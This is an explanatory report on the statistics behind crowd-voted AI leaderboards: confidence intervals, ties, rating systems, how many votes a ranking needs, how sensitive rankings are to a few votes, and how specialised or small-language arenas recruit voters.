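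uncertainty = H⁻¹ × S × H⁻¹

The formula is called a sandwich because S sits between two copies of H⁻¹. If the statistical model is true, S equals H and the formula reduces to the textbook one. If the statistical model is only roughly right, the sandwich intervals still describe the uncertainty in the best-fitting strengths, but they don't show whether giving each AI model a single strength was a good idea.

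Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap and the sandwich in simulations and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples. They also generated votes from known strengths and checked how often the intervals contained the right values. Over 20 trials, the intervals did so about as often as they should, regardless of the number of models. The site used the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena switched to a direct formula based on the same theory as the sandwich. Arena found that the new intervals closely matched the old ones and took much less computation.

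These intervals may still be too narrow if some people vote very often, because a hundred votes from one person are weaker evidence about the public than a hundred votes from different people. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* notes that its Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes.

A narrow interval also doesn't guarantee that the order would stay the same after a small change in the data. Huang, Shen and colleagues used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on the gap between two models, then removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. This is a worst case, because the method searches for the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would rarely change anything. But it shows how small the gap at the top can be. Rankings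 from MT-Bench were more robust, which the researchers think is probably due to its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

### From scores to ranks

A model's cautious rank on Arena is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. The table shows this rank for four models from the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's software package for calculating the leaderboards. The scores come from a public set of about 140,000 votes, and the ranks are based on only these four models.

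| Model | Score | 95% interval | Cautious rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,124 | 1,118 to 1,131 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1,098 | 1,082 to 1,114 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| o3 | 1,079 | 1,073 to 1,086 | 2 | 3 | 2–4 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1,071 | 1,064 to 1,079 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval entirely above o3's, so o3 shares second place with the March preview. Grok 3 is third because its interval overlaps with o3's but lies below those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the March preview.

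Chiang and colleagues explain that this rank is unlikely to place a model too low but can place it too high. A new model with few votes has a wide interval, which improves its rank. A reader who wants to avoid overrating new models should look at the other end of the range.

On 14 November 2025 LMArena announced that it would show a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores. The best rank in the spread is the old cautious rank, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of that model's interval.

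Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In the table, the March preview's spread is 2–3 and Grok 3's is 3–4, so they count as tied, even though the preview's whole interval is above Grok 3's. Comparing the intervals directly is more informative here.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is probably better. For example, the March preview leads o3 by 18.5 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the variances in the sample output give a 95% interval of about 1 to 36 points for this lead, so the preview is probably better. For choosing between two particular models, the interval for the difference between their scores is more useful than their separate intervals.

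Intervals calculated separately for each model are too narrow for judging a whole leaderboard. If each of the 427 intervals on Text Arena has a 5% chance of missing the true score, about 21 will miss. The guarantee behind the cautious rank needs wider intervals that contain all the true scores at once. Chiang and colleagues published both kinds because the wider ones are very conservative.

### Running the calculation yourself

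Arena-Rank is free to use under the Apache 2.0 licence, and LMArena says that all its leaderboards run on it. It replaced older code that the company had stopped maintaining. The user supplies a table listing the two models and the winner of each battle, and the package returns scores, intervals and variances. It includes inverse weighting and can add terms for other influences on votes, such as style. It is more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because it does not need the bootstrap and partly because it uses JAX, a library that speeds up numerical work.

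The package separates data preparation from fitting, so an operator can prepare the votes once and compare several methods. It works for any contest between pairs, and its examples include basketball seasons and video-game tournaments. A small arena therefore has little reason to write its own ranking code. However, the package leaves out the earlier steps that filter votes, so outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the current leaderboard even with all the data.

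### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses, but many votes are neither. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

Arena has counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Its code gave each decisive vote a weight of 2 and entered each tie as one win and one loss, each with a weight of 1. Counting ties this way pulls scores together. If model A beats model B 60 times, loses 40 times and ties 50 times, A has the equivalent of 85 wins in 150 battles, and its lead is 47 points instead of the 70 it would have without the ties.

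An operator can instead leave ties out, which experiments by Tang and colleagues support. Omitting ties improved Elo's predictions the most, by 3.0%, compared with 1.1% for Bradley-Terry. Predictions of draws improved too. But leaving ties out discards the information that many users saw no difference between the two models, so a 70-point lead then describes only the battles in which the voter picked a winner.

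Some statistical models give ties a probability of their own. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges call a tie when the difference is too small for them to notice. The Davidson model, from 1970, uses a different formula, but in both models ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows. If equally strong AI models tie in 20% of battles, the Rao-Kupper model predicts ties in only about 7% of battles between AI models 400 points apart. But Tang and colleagues found that arena ties were only 4–11% rarer, in relative terms, even among the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

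Ameli and colleagues therefore gave each model several tie parameters of its own, so that some pairs can tie more often than others regardless of the gap between them. They applied this to 1,374,996 Arena comparisons, 20.4% of which were ties. They fitted each version once to all the data and once to 90% of it, testing the second fit on the remaining 10%. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs that met often. The two columns cover different numbers of battles, so figures are comparable only within a column.

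| Rao-Kupper version | Error on the data used for fitting | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter for all models | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 tie parameters per model | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 tie parameters per model | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Ten parameters per model roughly halved the error on new data. Twenty fitted the old data even better but lost nearly all of the improvement on new data, because the extra parameters had captured chance patterns. The paper also reports that its method reduces errors on ties about a hundredfold, but that figure is for the data used to fit the method. Ten parameters didn't improve another measure of error on new data, which compares the predicted and actual shares of wins, losses and ties.

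The same paper adds covariance, which lets the performances of different models vary together. The same gap in strength can then mean a 60% win rate for one pair and 55% for another. The models still have a single order, so this doesn't solve the problem of circular preferences. Covariance improved the fit of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model considerably, but only reduced its error on new data from 27.4 to 27.1.

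These choices had little effect on the leading chatbots, whose ranks stayed stable across the 12 versions that Ameli and colleagues compared. Lower-ranked chatbots moved more. Covariance changed the order more than the treatment of ties did. Counting a tie as half a win is therefore good enough for ranking the leading models. An operator who wants to predict how often users will see no difference needs an explicit model of ties, and should test it on votes that weren't used to fit it.

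### The case for Glicko

Glicko is a chess rating system that keeps two numbers for each player, a rating and a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation falls as the player plays more games. Suppose a model beats an equally rated opponent whose rating is certain. The winner gains about 86 points if its deviation is 200, but only 7 if its deviation is 50. Glicko also gives less weight to results against opponents with uncertain ratings.

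Daynauth and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared Glicko with Elo, Bradley-Terry and a Markov chain method. In the Markov chain, imaginary walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a battle, and the models they visit most rank highest. The researchers tested the methods on the uneven Arena data and on SLAM, a dataset of 2,858 comparisons in which each of 11 models had 501–529 battles.

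They tested whether each system ranked three models in the right order when the first had won most of its battles against the second, and the second had won most of its battles against the third. They also fitted each system to 75% of the battles, used it to predict the wins in the rest, and graded the predictions with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
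|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo made the best predictions on the Arena data, but the researchers advise against using it. They tried 100 settings for each system that has settings to tune, and Elo's results varied most. Even with 10,000 shuffles each, two runs of Elo ranked two models in opposite orders. The researchers recommend Glicko for large datasets with uneven numbers of battles, because its predictions were almost as good as Elo's and much less sensitive to its settings. For small datasets, and for large ones with balanced battles, they recommend Bradley-Terry, which has no settings to tune.

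The evidence against Bradley-Terry is mixed. The researchers argue that it overrates strong models that have played few battles, and adding weights to the fit made little difference in their test. But Bradley-Terry kept the order of three models far more often than Glicko, even on the uneven data. Michigan Engineering's summary, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, overstates the problem by suggesting that Bradley-Terry is accurate only if every model has the same number of comparisons.

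A later test by Tang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. It included draws as a third possible outcome. Glicko-2, a newer version of Glicko, correctly predicted 46.95% of search battles, and a vote-by-vote Bradley-Terry model correctly predicted 46.28%. For battles with images, the figures were 46.88% and 46.96%. Elo was typically 3.6 percentage points behind the other systems, although it had led the Michigan test. The two studies measured accuracy differently, so neither shows which system is best for every arena.

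Glicko's advantage is clearest for a model with very few votes. If a new model wins its first five battles, the basic Bradley-Terry fit has no finite estimate of its strength, because a higher strength always makes five wins more likely. Glicko gives it a high but finite rating with a large deviation. An operator who prefers Bradley-Terry can add a small penalty for extreme strengths, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in their extended version, or wait for more votes before listing the model. Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes makes such cases very unlikely on its leaderboard, but a small arena that lists models after 20 or 30 battles will see them regularly.

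## Working out how many votes a ranking needs

A thousand votes per model are enough to tell a good model from a poor one but far too few to rank today's leading models, because the number of votes needed rises steeply as the gap between two models shrinks. An operator can estimate that number in advance.

### The rule for one pair

The preference margin, written δ, is the distance between a model's win rate against another model and 50%. A model that wins 56% of the battles has a margin of 0.06. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of votes that will detect a margin:

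n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Detecting a margin of 0.06 therefore takes about 731 votes. With that many, the test would find the difference in 90% of repeated experiments (its power). If the two models were equal, it would wrongly find a difference in 5% of experiments.

The formula contains a square because chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. With n votes between similar models, the measured win rate typically misses the true one by about 0.5 / √n, the standard error. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true margin were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short by chance. For 90% of them to reach significance, the true margin has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger, or 3.24 in total. Setting the margin δ equal to 3.24 × 0.5 / √n and solving for n gives the formula, so halving the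 margin quadruples the number of votes needed.

The same rule works for Arena scores, once the chess formula has turned a score gap into a win rate.

| Score gap | Stronger model's win rate | Margin δ | Decisive votes between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | 0.140 | 134 |
| 42 points | 56.0% | 0.060 | 731 |
| 15 points | 52.2% | 0.022 | about 5,700 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | 0.010 | about 26,000 |
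| 2 points | 50.3% | 0.003 | about 317,000 |

For gaps below 100 points, a handy shortcut is to divide 1.27 million by the square of the gap.

The formula counts only decisive votes, those that pick a winner. In the Arena data that Chen and colleagues analysed, more than a third of votes were ties or rejections of both answers. At that rate, collecting 731 decisive votes takes about 1,140 votes in total. It takes even more battles, because many users leave without voting.

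An operator rarely knows the margin beforehand. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes, and gives the example of a model that wins 56% of 50. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The operator would need only 66 votes if the true rate were 70%, but no number would be enough if it were 50%. A pilot can reveal a large gap but is little help in detecting a small one. It is safer to choose the smallest gap worth knowing about and plan for enough votes to detect it. If the votes run out before then, Lee recommends reporting that the test was too small, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the models are equally good.

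### How close real models are

Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Six pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, a margin that requires 506 votes, slightly more than the 500 Lee treats as the most a pair typically gets. With only 34 pairs, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 34%, assuming the pairs were a random sample.

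Most of the other pairs were easy to separate. The median margin across all 34 pairs was 0.321, which is a win rate of 82% and would take 26 votes to detect. Lee attributes this to clear contests attracting more votes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how Chiang and colleagues chose pairs, since they deliberately showed similar models together more often.

Such lopsided pairs have little bearing on the top of the current table. On 22 November 2026 the top ten models on Text Arena were within 26 points of each other, so no two had a predicted margin above 0.04. Lee also found close contests outside chat, with margins of 0.10 or less in 14.2% of comparisons between image models and 41% of comparisons between coding models on BigCodeArena.

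These vote counts assume that votes are independent. Votes may not be independent if, for example, a popular video sends many like-minded people to an arena in the same week. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of votes gives only as much information as 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.001, that limit is 1,000. Reliably detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes, so no number of votes with this correlation would be enough.

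Lee looked for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found a negligible effect. However, more than 99.9% of the prompts occurred only once for a given pair of models, so the check had almost no repeated prompts. It also didn't test whether votes from the same person resemble each other.

### The top of the table in September 2026

In the first week of September, Claude Fable 5 led Text Arena with 1,507 ±5 points from 27,189 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) had 1,505 ±4 from 72,099 votes. The tenth model had 1,492, so the top ten were within 15 points of each other.

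If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For the top two models that is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, more than three times the two-point gap between them. Fable 5 may have been up to about 8 points better than the second-place model or 4 points worse. Comparing Fable 5 with each of the other top-ten models in the same way separates it from those in sixth to tenth place but not from those in second to fifth.

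Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 (High) were still too close to rank after collecting about 30,000 more votes between them. By 22 November, the gap had shrunk to one point, with IT之家 listing Fable 5 at 1,504 ±4 and Opus 4.6 (High) at 1,503 ±3.

Fable 5's own record shows how slowly precision improves. The August figures come from an earlier report by IT之家.

| End of week | Votes for Claude Fable 5 | 95% interval |
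|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | 17,799 | ±6 |
| 6 September 2026 | 27,189 | ±5 |
| 22 November 2026 | 45,315 | ±4 |

An interval of ±2 points would take four times as many votes as ±4, or about 180,000. At the autumn's pace of 235 votes a day, Fable 5 would reach that total in another 19 months. A leading model can easily go out of date before it collects that many votes. Anthropic already had two successors to Fable 5 on the November list, Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

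### Votes against other models count too

The figure of 317,000 votes for a two-point gap applies if the two models battle only each other. An arena can need far fewer direct battles between them because the Bradley-Terry model also uses their battles with common opponents.

Suppose models A and B have similar strength and have met 100 times, and each has also met model C 100 times. Comparing A with B through C combines the errors of two measurements, so it is only as precise as 50 direct battles. But an arena with 50 models provides 48 such indirect comparisons. If all pairs meet equally often, these together add as much information as 24 times the direct battles, so the comparison between A and B is as precise as if they had met 25 times as often and only their direct battles counted.

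Detecting a 15-point gap between any two of 50 models would take about 6.9 million decisive votes if the operator tested each of the 1,225 pairs separately. Pooling the votes reduces this to about 277,000. For a single pair, direct battles are still more efficient. Two models 15 points apart need about 5,700 battles against each other, or about 11,300 each against the whole field. But pooled votes also help to place every other model, assuming that one strength describes each model against all opponents.

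For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established scores, the 95% interval is roughly ±680 / √votes. This formula gives intervals close to those in the November ranking.

| Model | Votes | Interval from the formula | Interval on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,262 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27,193 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,315 | ±3.2 | ±4 |
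| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 84,188 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon therefore had a margin of error of about 11 points, so the votes had not settled which model was first. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for a model to be listed, the formula gives an interval of a little over ±20. That agrees with September's coding category, where a model with 935 votes had an interval of ±20.

Adding models to an arena widens the intervals unless the arena also attracts more votes, because the same votes are spread across more models. Chiang and colleagues found this in simulations that added models while keeping the number of votes fixed. So far, Arena's votes have grown faster than its number of models. Arena recorded 280 models and 4,722,035 votes on its text leaderboard on 5 December 2025, or about 34,000 votes per model, since each vote counts for two models. By November 2026 the average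 had risen to 43,000, despite 147 more models. Without the new votes, it would have fallen to 22,000, and a typical interval would have become nearly a quarter wider.

Part of the growth comes from the battles that Arena now inserts into direct chats. Arena said in May 2026 that counting these votes would narrow the intervals and stabilise ranks faster. It counts only the votes that pick a winner, so each is more informative on average than a vote from an ordinary mix that includes ties.

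### A topic with three votes a day

A ranking for one narrow topic can use only the votes on that topic. In early 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 50 models and received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. Many of the topics Chiang and colleagues identified, such as help with SQL databases, each made up about 0.2% of prompts.

Giving each of 50 models 1,000 battles takes 25,000 votes, since every battle involves two models. If an arena collects 1,500 votes a day, a topic with a 0.2% share gets three a day, so ranking the models on that topic would take almost 23 years.

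Text Arena gained about 12,800 votes a day between December 2025 and November 2026, including about 26 a day on the same topic. At that rate, ranking 50 models would now take about two years and eight months. But giving each of the leaderboard's 427 models 1,000 battles requires 213,500 votes, which would still take almost 23 years because the number of models has grown about as fast as the number of votes.

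The wait is much shorter for a broad category. Software and IT services account for a third of the text votes, so the same 213,500 votes would arrive in about seven weeks. Arena's expert category lies between the two. On 5 November 2025 Arena showed 209,178 expert votes on 213 models, an average of nearly 2,000 per model, since each vote compares two models. Some models had far fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shared first place, had a score of 1,503 ±26 from only 562 votes.

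A niche arena, one for a single profession, task or language, needs fewer votes if it ranks fewer models. Ten models at 1,000 battles each need 5,000 votes. Early Chatbot Arena users cast an average of 2.7 votes each, so a niche arena with similar users would need about 1,850 of them. For a ranking within three months, those 1,850 voters are the arena's critical mass, the minimum number of active voters it needs to produce a usable ranking in reasonable time. Fifty models would raise the figure to about 9,300. Voters who return every week would lower it, but repeated votes from the same few people are less representative of the whole profession. The ranking would still have intervals of about ±20 points, too wide to order ten models as close as September's leaders.

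### Choosing which models meet

Adaptive pairing can get more from a limited number of votes by favouring pairs of models where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most, rather than drawing pairs at random. Chiang and colleagues calculate this reduction from how much a pair's results vary and how many votes it already has. If two pairs have equally variable results, one more vote reduces the uncertainty about 930 times as much for a pair with 10 votes as for a pair with 1,000, so the arena draws the first pair about 930 times as often.

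To test the rule, they fitted strengths to 213,576 real votes and used those strengths to generate artificial battles. Estimating the win rates between pairs to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with adaptive pairing and 6,800 with random pairing, or 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 units of strength, or 52 points on the chess scale, took 16,400 votes with adaptive pairing and 17,200 with random pairing, only 5% more.

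The method probably helps less with scores because Bradley-Terry already uses other battles to estimate results for rarely tested pairs, whereas a win-rate table built only from direct meetings does not. The researchers also designed the method to improve win rates. An arena that publishes scores can therefore expect little benefit from it. In the niche example, saving 5% of the votes would shorten a 23-year wait by about a year.

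Adaptive pairing can help more when the goal is to measure one particular model. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, added 12 artificial votes to existing data and measured how much a chosen model's interval narrowed. Their method of choosing opponents narrowed it by 0.37% on average, an Arena-style rule by 0.32%, and random pairing by 0.02%. Random pairing did badly largely because most random pairs don't include the chosen model. An operator can use adaptive pairing to score a new model sooner, but this leaves fewer votes for other models.

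### Choosing which prompts to use

Adaptive pairing chooses which models to compare. Lee instead examined which kinds of prompts the votes should go to once a pair is chosen.

The number of votes needed depends on where the models differ. For example, two models might be equally good on nine of ten equally common types of prompt, while one wins 80% of battles on the tenth. That model's overall win rate is 53%, a lead that takes about 2,900 votes to detect. On the tenth type alone, about 29 votes would be enough. An operator could collect 30 votes on each type to find the promising one, then concentrate on it, and need only a few hundred votes in total.

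If the win rate is 53% on every type, the search doesn't help, because a vote on one type is worth as much as a vote on any other. Any types that stand out in the 300 exploratory votes do so by luck. Lee proves that when the difference is spread this thinly, no scheme can do substantially better in the worst case than giving each type its natural share of the votes.

Lee then replayed existing votes to see which situation is more common. On Chatbot Arena, the two-stage search did not improve detection on average and sometimes made it worse. On MT-Bench, which has several human judgments for each question, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models. A few pairs accounted for most of this gain.

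Dividing prompts more finely could still save votes, despite the Arena result. Few prompts occurred twice, so Lee had to group them coarsely, for example by language. Differences between topics can be much larger. At the win rates that Chiang and colleagues found, GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b-chat would take about a dozen votes to detect on Python games and 2,400 on movie recommendations. But an operator who concentrates on Python games learns which model is better at them, and can't present the result as a general ranking.

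Lee also recommends carefully selected prompts for small budgets, arguing that they produce larger margins than Arena's open prompts. The paper's figures give this only weak support. The median margin on MT-Bench was 0.285, smaller than Arena's 0.321, and the share of close pairs was slightly higher, at 3 of 15. Lee also cites the variation in win rates between prompts, which was about 1.5 times as large on Arena as on MT-Bench for the same pairs of models. But Arena has only one vote per prompt, so each prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%, and disagreement between voters looks like a difference between prompts. The comparison is uneven because MT-Bench's repeated judgments let Lee separate the two.

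### When a handful of votes decides the order

If the gap between two models is tiny, a few votes can change which one ranks higher, as Huang, Shen and colleagues showed by removing votes. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended that test to adding or reversing votes, and to seven datasets.

In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing five of the most influential votes, reversing three, or adding nine was enough to replace the leader. Other rankings varied widely.

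| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Reversals that change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 64 models | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

Any ranking with two close leaders has this sensitivity, and the basketball result shows that it isn't limited to chatbots or careless voters. For a model that wins about half its battles, turning one win into a loss lowers its rating by roughly 695 points divided by its number of votes. In November, Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of the next three models. Turning wins into losses in 65 of its 45,315 results would have erased that lead. Those 65 votes are 0.0007% of all the votes on Text Arena.

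When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the overall order hardly moved. Even reversing 30 well-chosen votes swapped only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models in the Arena data. The top rank can therefore be fragile while most of the ranking is stable.

The researchers also applied a stricter test, in which the lower model's whole interval had to end up above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. Between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, for example, the number of votes that had to be removed rose from 2 to 19. Readers who treat models with overlapping intervals as tied therefore have some protection, though 19 is still a small share of 57,477 votes.

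Removing a whole model had broader effects. Deleting the most influential model in the Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by ten places. The best predictor of these changes was how well connected the deleted model was to the others. Arenas therefore have good reason to keep a retired model's battles in the calculation, as Arena does.

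## Running an arena for a specialised task or a small language

A niche arena with ten models may need about 1,850 voters, and they are hard to find. People visit an arena to get free answers from good models. Some also want a leaderboard that helps them choose a model, but it becomes useful only after many people have voted.

Suppose a new arena for tax questions offers ten models. In its first month, 20 accountants visit and cast an average of 2.7 votes each, as early Chatbot Arena users did. Each model then has about 11 battles, and its score has a margin of error of about ±200 points. The accountants learn almost nothing from such a ranking and have little reason to recommend the site to colleagues.

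Arena could offer visitors unreleased models that they couldn't try elsewhere, and Asplund, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, attributes its unpaid crowd of 5 million people a month to this. A laboratory that tests an unreleased model wants many votes quickly, so it has little reason to choose a small site. The accountants can also use the public models on Arena for free.

Specialised fields have fewer people who can judge the answers, and each judgment takes longer. Graduate students needed three to five minutes to recheck an Arena battle. At that rate, the 5,000 votes for a ten-model ranking take 250 to 420 hours of expert work. Experts do this work unpaid in a niche arena, but they can get paid for similar work elsewhere. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI pay people to help refine AI models, and Mercor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in 2026, as Constantin reports.

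### Recruiting speakers of a language

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), a research team in the Basque Country, adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Basque in several ways and wanted to know which version people preferred (*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*). They invited anyone who spoke Basque to vote, and about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes in a single 14-day campaign. That is an average of 7.7 votes each, almost three times the early Chatbot Arena average.

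Participants first reported their education and their level of Basque. Most had a degree and spoke the language very well. They judged the content and the language of each pair of answers separately, because a model can give a correct answer in poor Basque. If the two judgments conflicted, they also had to say which answer was better overall.

The team offered prizes for activity, which increased participation but also attracted people who voted as often as possible without caring about quality. The team looked for these people with automatic rules and manual checks, and banned those it found. Any prize for activity encourages this behaviour, because the quickest way to win is to vote without reading.

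The table shows some of the results. The 8B and 70B models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Overall score | 90% interval | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,188 | 1,171 to 1,201 | 1,093 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,153 | 1,132 to 1,166 | 1,082 |
| The team's 70B model | 1,141 | 1,130 to 1,156 | 1,083 |
| The team's best 8B model, bilingual instructions | 1,050 | 1,036 to 1,063 | 1,038 |
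| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 722 | 705 to 741 | 783 |

Two weeks of voting were enough to put GPT-4o first and to show that the team's larger model was about as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three were practically equal in language quality. The votes also showed that adapting the small model had greatly improved it, but not which adaptation was best, because the three leading 8B versions scored 1,050, 1,050 and 1,038, with overlapping intervals.

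The French government instead built a permanent site, compar:IA, which its Ministry of Culture and digital directorate opened in October 2024. By 7 February 2026 it had received more than 300,000 visitors and collected over 250,000 votes, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, though the vote total seems to include reactions to single messages. Visitors get no pay or badges and need no account. They tick a box to allow reuse of their data and can then try any of 104 models. After voting, they see the names of the two models and an estimate of how much energy the answers used.

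The compar:IA team seeks many of its voters through education. PIX, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it this way in 2026. If one in ten voted once, they would add 150,000 votes. More than 1,400 people have also registered to lead workshops where participants discuss the models' answers together.

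Schools and public bodies can help a new arena collect votes before it has a good ranking to attract voters, because a teacher can use the site in class without one. compar:IA collected votes for about 13 months before it published its first leaderboard in November 2025.

This way of recruiting also affects what the ranking measures. Science, technology and education make up 32% of compar:IA's prompts, which the team thinks may be because schools use it heavily. A company that wants a model for French contracts therefore learns less from the ranking than it might expect from the number of votes. Without accounts, the operators also can't easily tell whether many of the votes came from the same person.

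*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the site's data, counts 137,293 French conversations in which the user picked a winner, and 116 models with at least 100 battles. The models average about 2,400 battles each, enough for an interval of about ±14 points. But in 19% of these votes the user had chosen the two models, and may have recognised which model wrote each answer. In another 8%, the site deliberately paired a large model with a small one. Visitors can learn something about model size from those battles, but the results do little to separate the leaders.

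### Finding people who can judge

Researchers may visit an arena that helps them with their own work. For each question, SciArena searches more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers, then gives both models the same 30 passages. The visitor receives two long answers with citations, so even someone who doesn't care about the ranking gets a short literature review.

To check whether researchers found this useful, the team had four of them each spend an hour using SciArena and several commercial tools. They found SciArena's sources more relevant than those of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and its answers faster than the long reports from OpenAI's and Google's research tools. All four said they were interested in using it again. Four people are too few to predict demand, but a trial like this takes little time, so an organiser can run one before spending months on a site.

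SciArena began by recruiting 102 researchers from four broad disciplines, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and giving them an hour of training. It later accepted votes from the public as well. *SciArena* reports 20,832 votes, and one passage seems to credit all of them to the trained researchers. But the battles on the January 2026 leaderboard, which also counts public votes, add up to about 20,600 votes, so the reported total almost certainly includes votes from both groups.

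The trained researchers judged consistently. When a second expert rejudged 400 examples, they agreed with the first expert on 82%. Researchers who rejudged their own examples after at least two weeks repeated their first choice 94% of the time, so carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement between experts.

A small arena can easily collect too many votes on some models and too few on others, as SciArena's leaderboard shows. Llama 4 Scout, in last place, had 2,112 battles, more than any other model, while the newer GPT-5.1 had only 200. OpenAI's o3 led with 1,151 points from 1,076 battles, 25 points ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus, which had 341 battles. By the rule for estimating intervals from vote counts, that lead had a margin of error of about 42 points, so the order of the two models was still uncertain. SciArena also publishes a score for each of four disciplines. If GPT-5.1's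 battles were evenly spread, it had about 50 in each discipline, and each score had an interval of nearly ±100 points.

MedArena invites clinicians to ask medical questions, which can include images. They vote using the same four choices as Arena's voters and can add a reason. The leaderboard of 1 November 2025 in *MedArena* (2026) ranks ten models and leaves out two that had too few votes. One ranked model, from Perplexity with web search, scored 1,021, with an interval from 983 to 1,064, which suggests it had fewer than 300 votes. An interval that wide can place a model in the upper or lower part of a table but can't reliably rank it against models with similar scores.

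In law, one developer ran a closed study instead of looking for visitors to vote. *Thomson* (2026) describes how legal experts compared the developer's system with those of leading AI companies. The experts saw two anonymous answers in random order and could prefer either one or neither. Legal research and general legal questions made up 78% of the tasks, and drafting only 6%. The developer also tested a version of its system without the legal tools, because the competitors had no comparable tools.

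A closed study can guarantee qualified judges and a realistic mix of tasks. But in this study, the company that ran the test also made one of the competing systems, and that system took part in every comparison. The other systems can therefore be ranked against each other only through their results against it. An independent organiser could use the same method but compare every pair of systems.

### Making each vote quicker

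3D Arena compares models that turn a picture into a three-dimensional object. Every model works from the same 100 pictures, so the site can store the resulting objects and show them to thousands of people. Visitors rotate two objects, choose one and move on to the next pair, without having to think of a prompt or wait for an answer.

*3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports that the site opened in June 2024 and had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users by 30 May 2025. The median user cast 8 votes, and only 3.7% cast more than 50. There may have been fewer comparisons than votes. If each vote were one comparison between two listed models, the leaderboard's counts for the 19 models would add up to about 246,000, but they add up to 112,033. The site may have recorded two votes for each comparison, which would mean about 60,000 comparisons. Even so, it collected far more than the 13,800 votes that 3DGen-Bench,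 a project in the same field, gathered from a closed group of experts.

Voters have to log in with an account from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A statistical test compares each user's choices with those of the community and flagged 31 accounts. Ebert gives the share of authentic users as 99.75%, although 31 flagged accounts out of 8,096 would leave 99.62%. The test flags only extreme departures from the majority, so it could miss dishonest users.

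People who vote quickly favour what they notice quickly. The same model, TRELLIS, appears on the leaderboard twice, once producing meshes and once producing Gaussian splats. A mesh is a surface made of connected polygons that game and animation software can use. A Gaussian splat is a cloud of soft coloured blobs that looks bright on screen but is harder to edit or animate. The splat version scored 78 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 61% of battles between the two.

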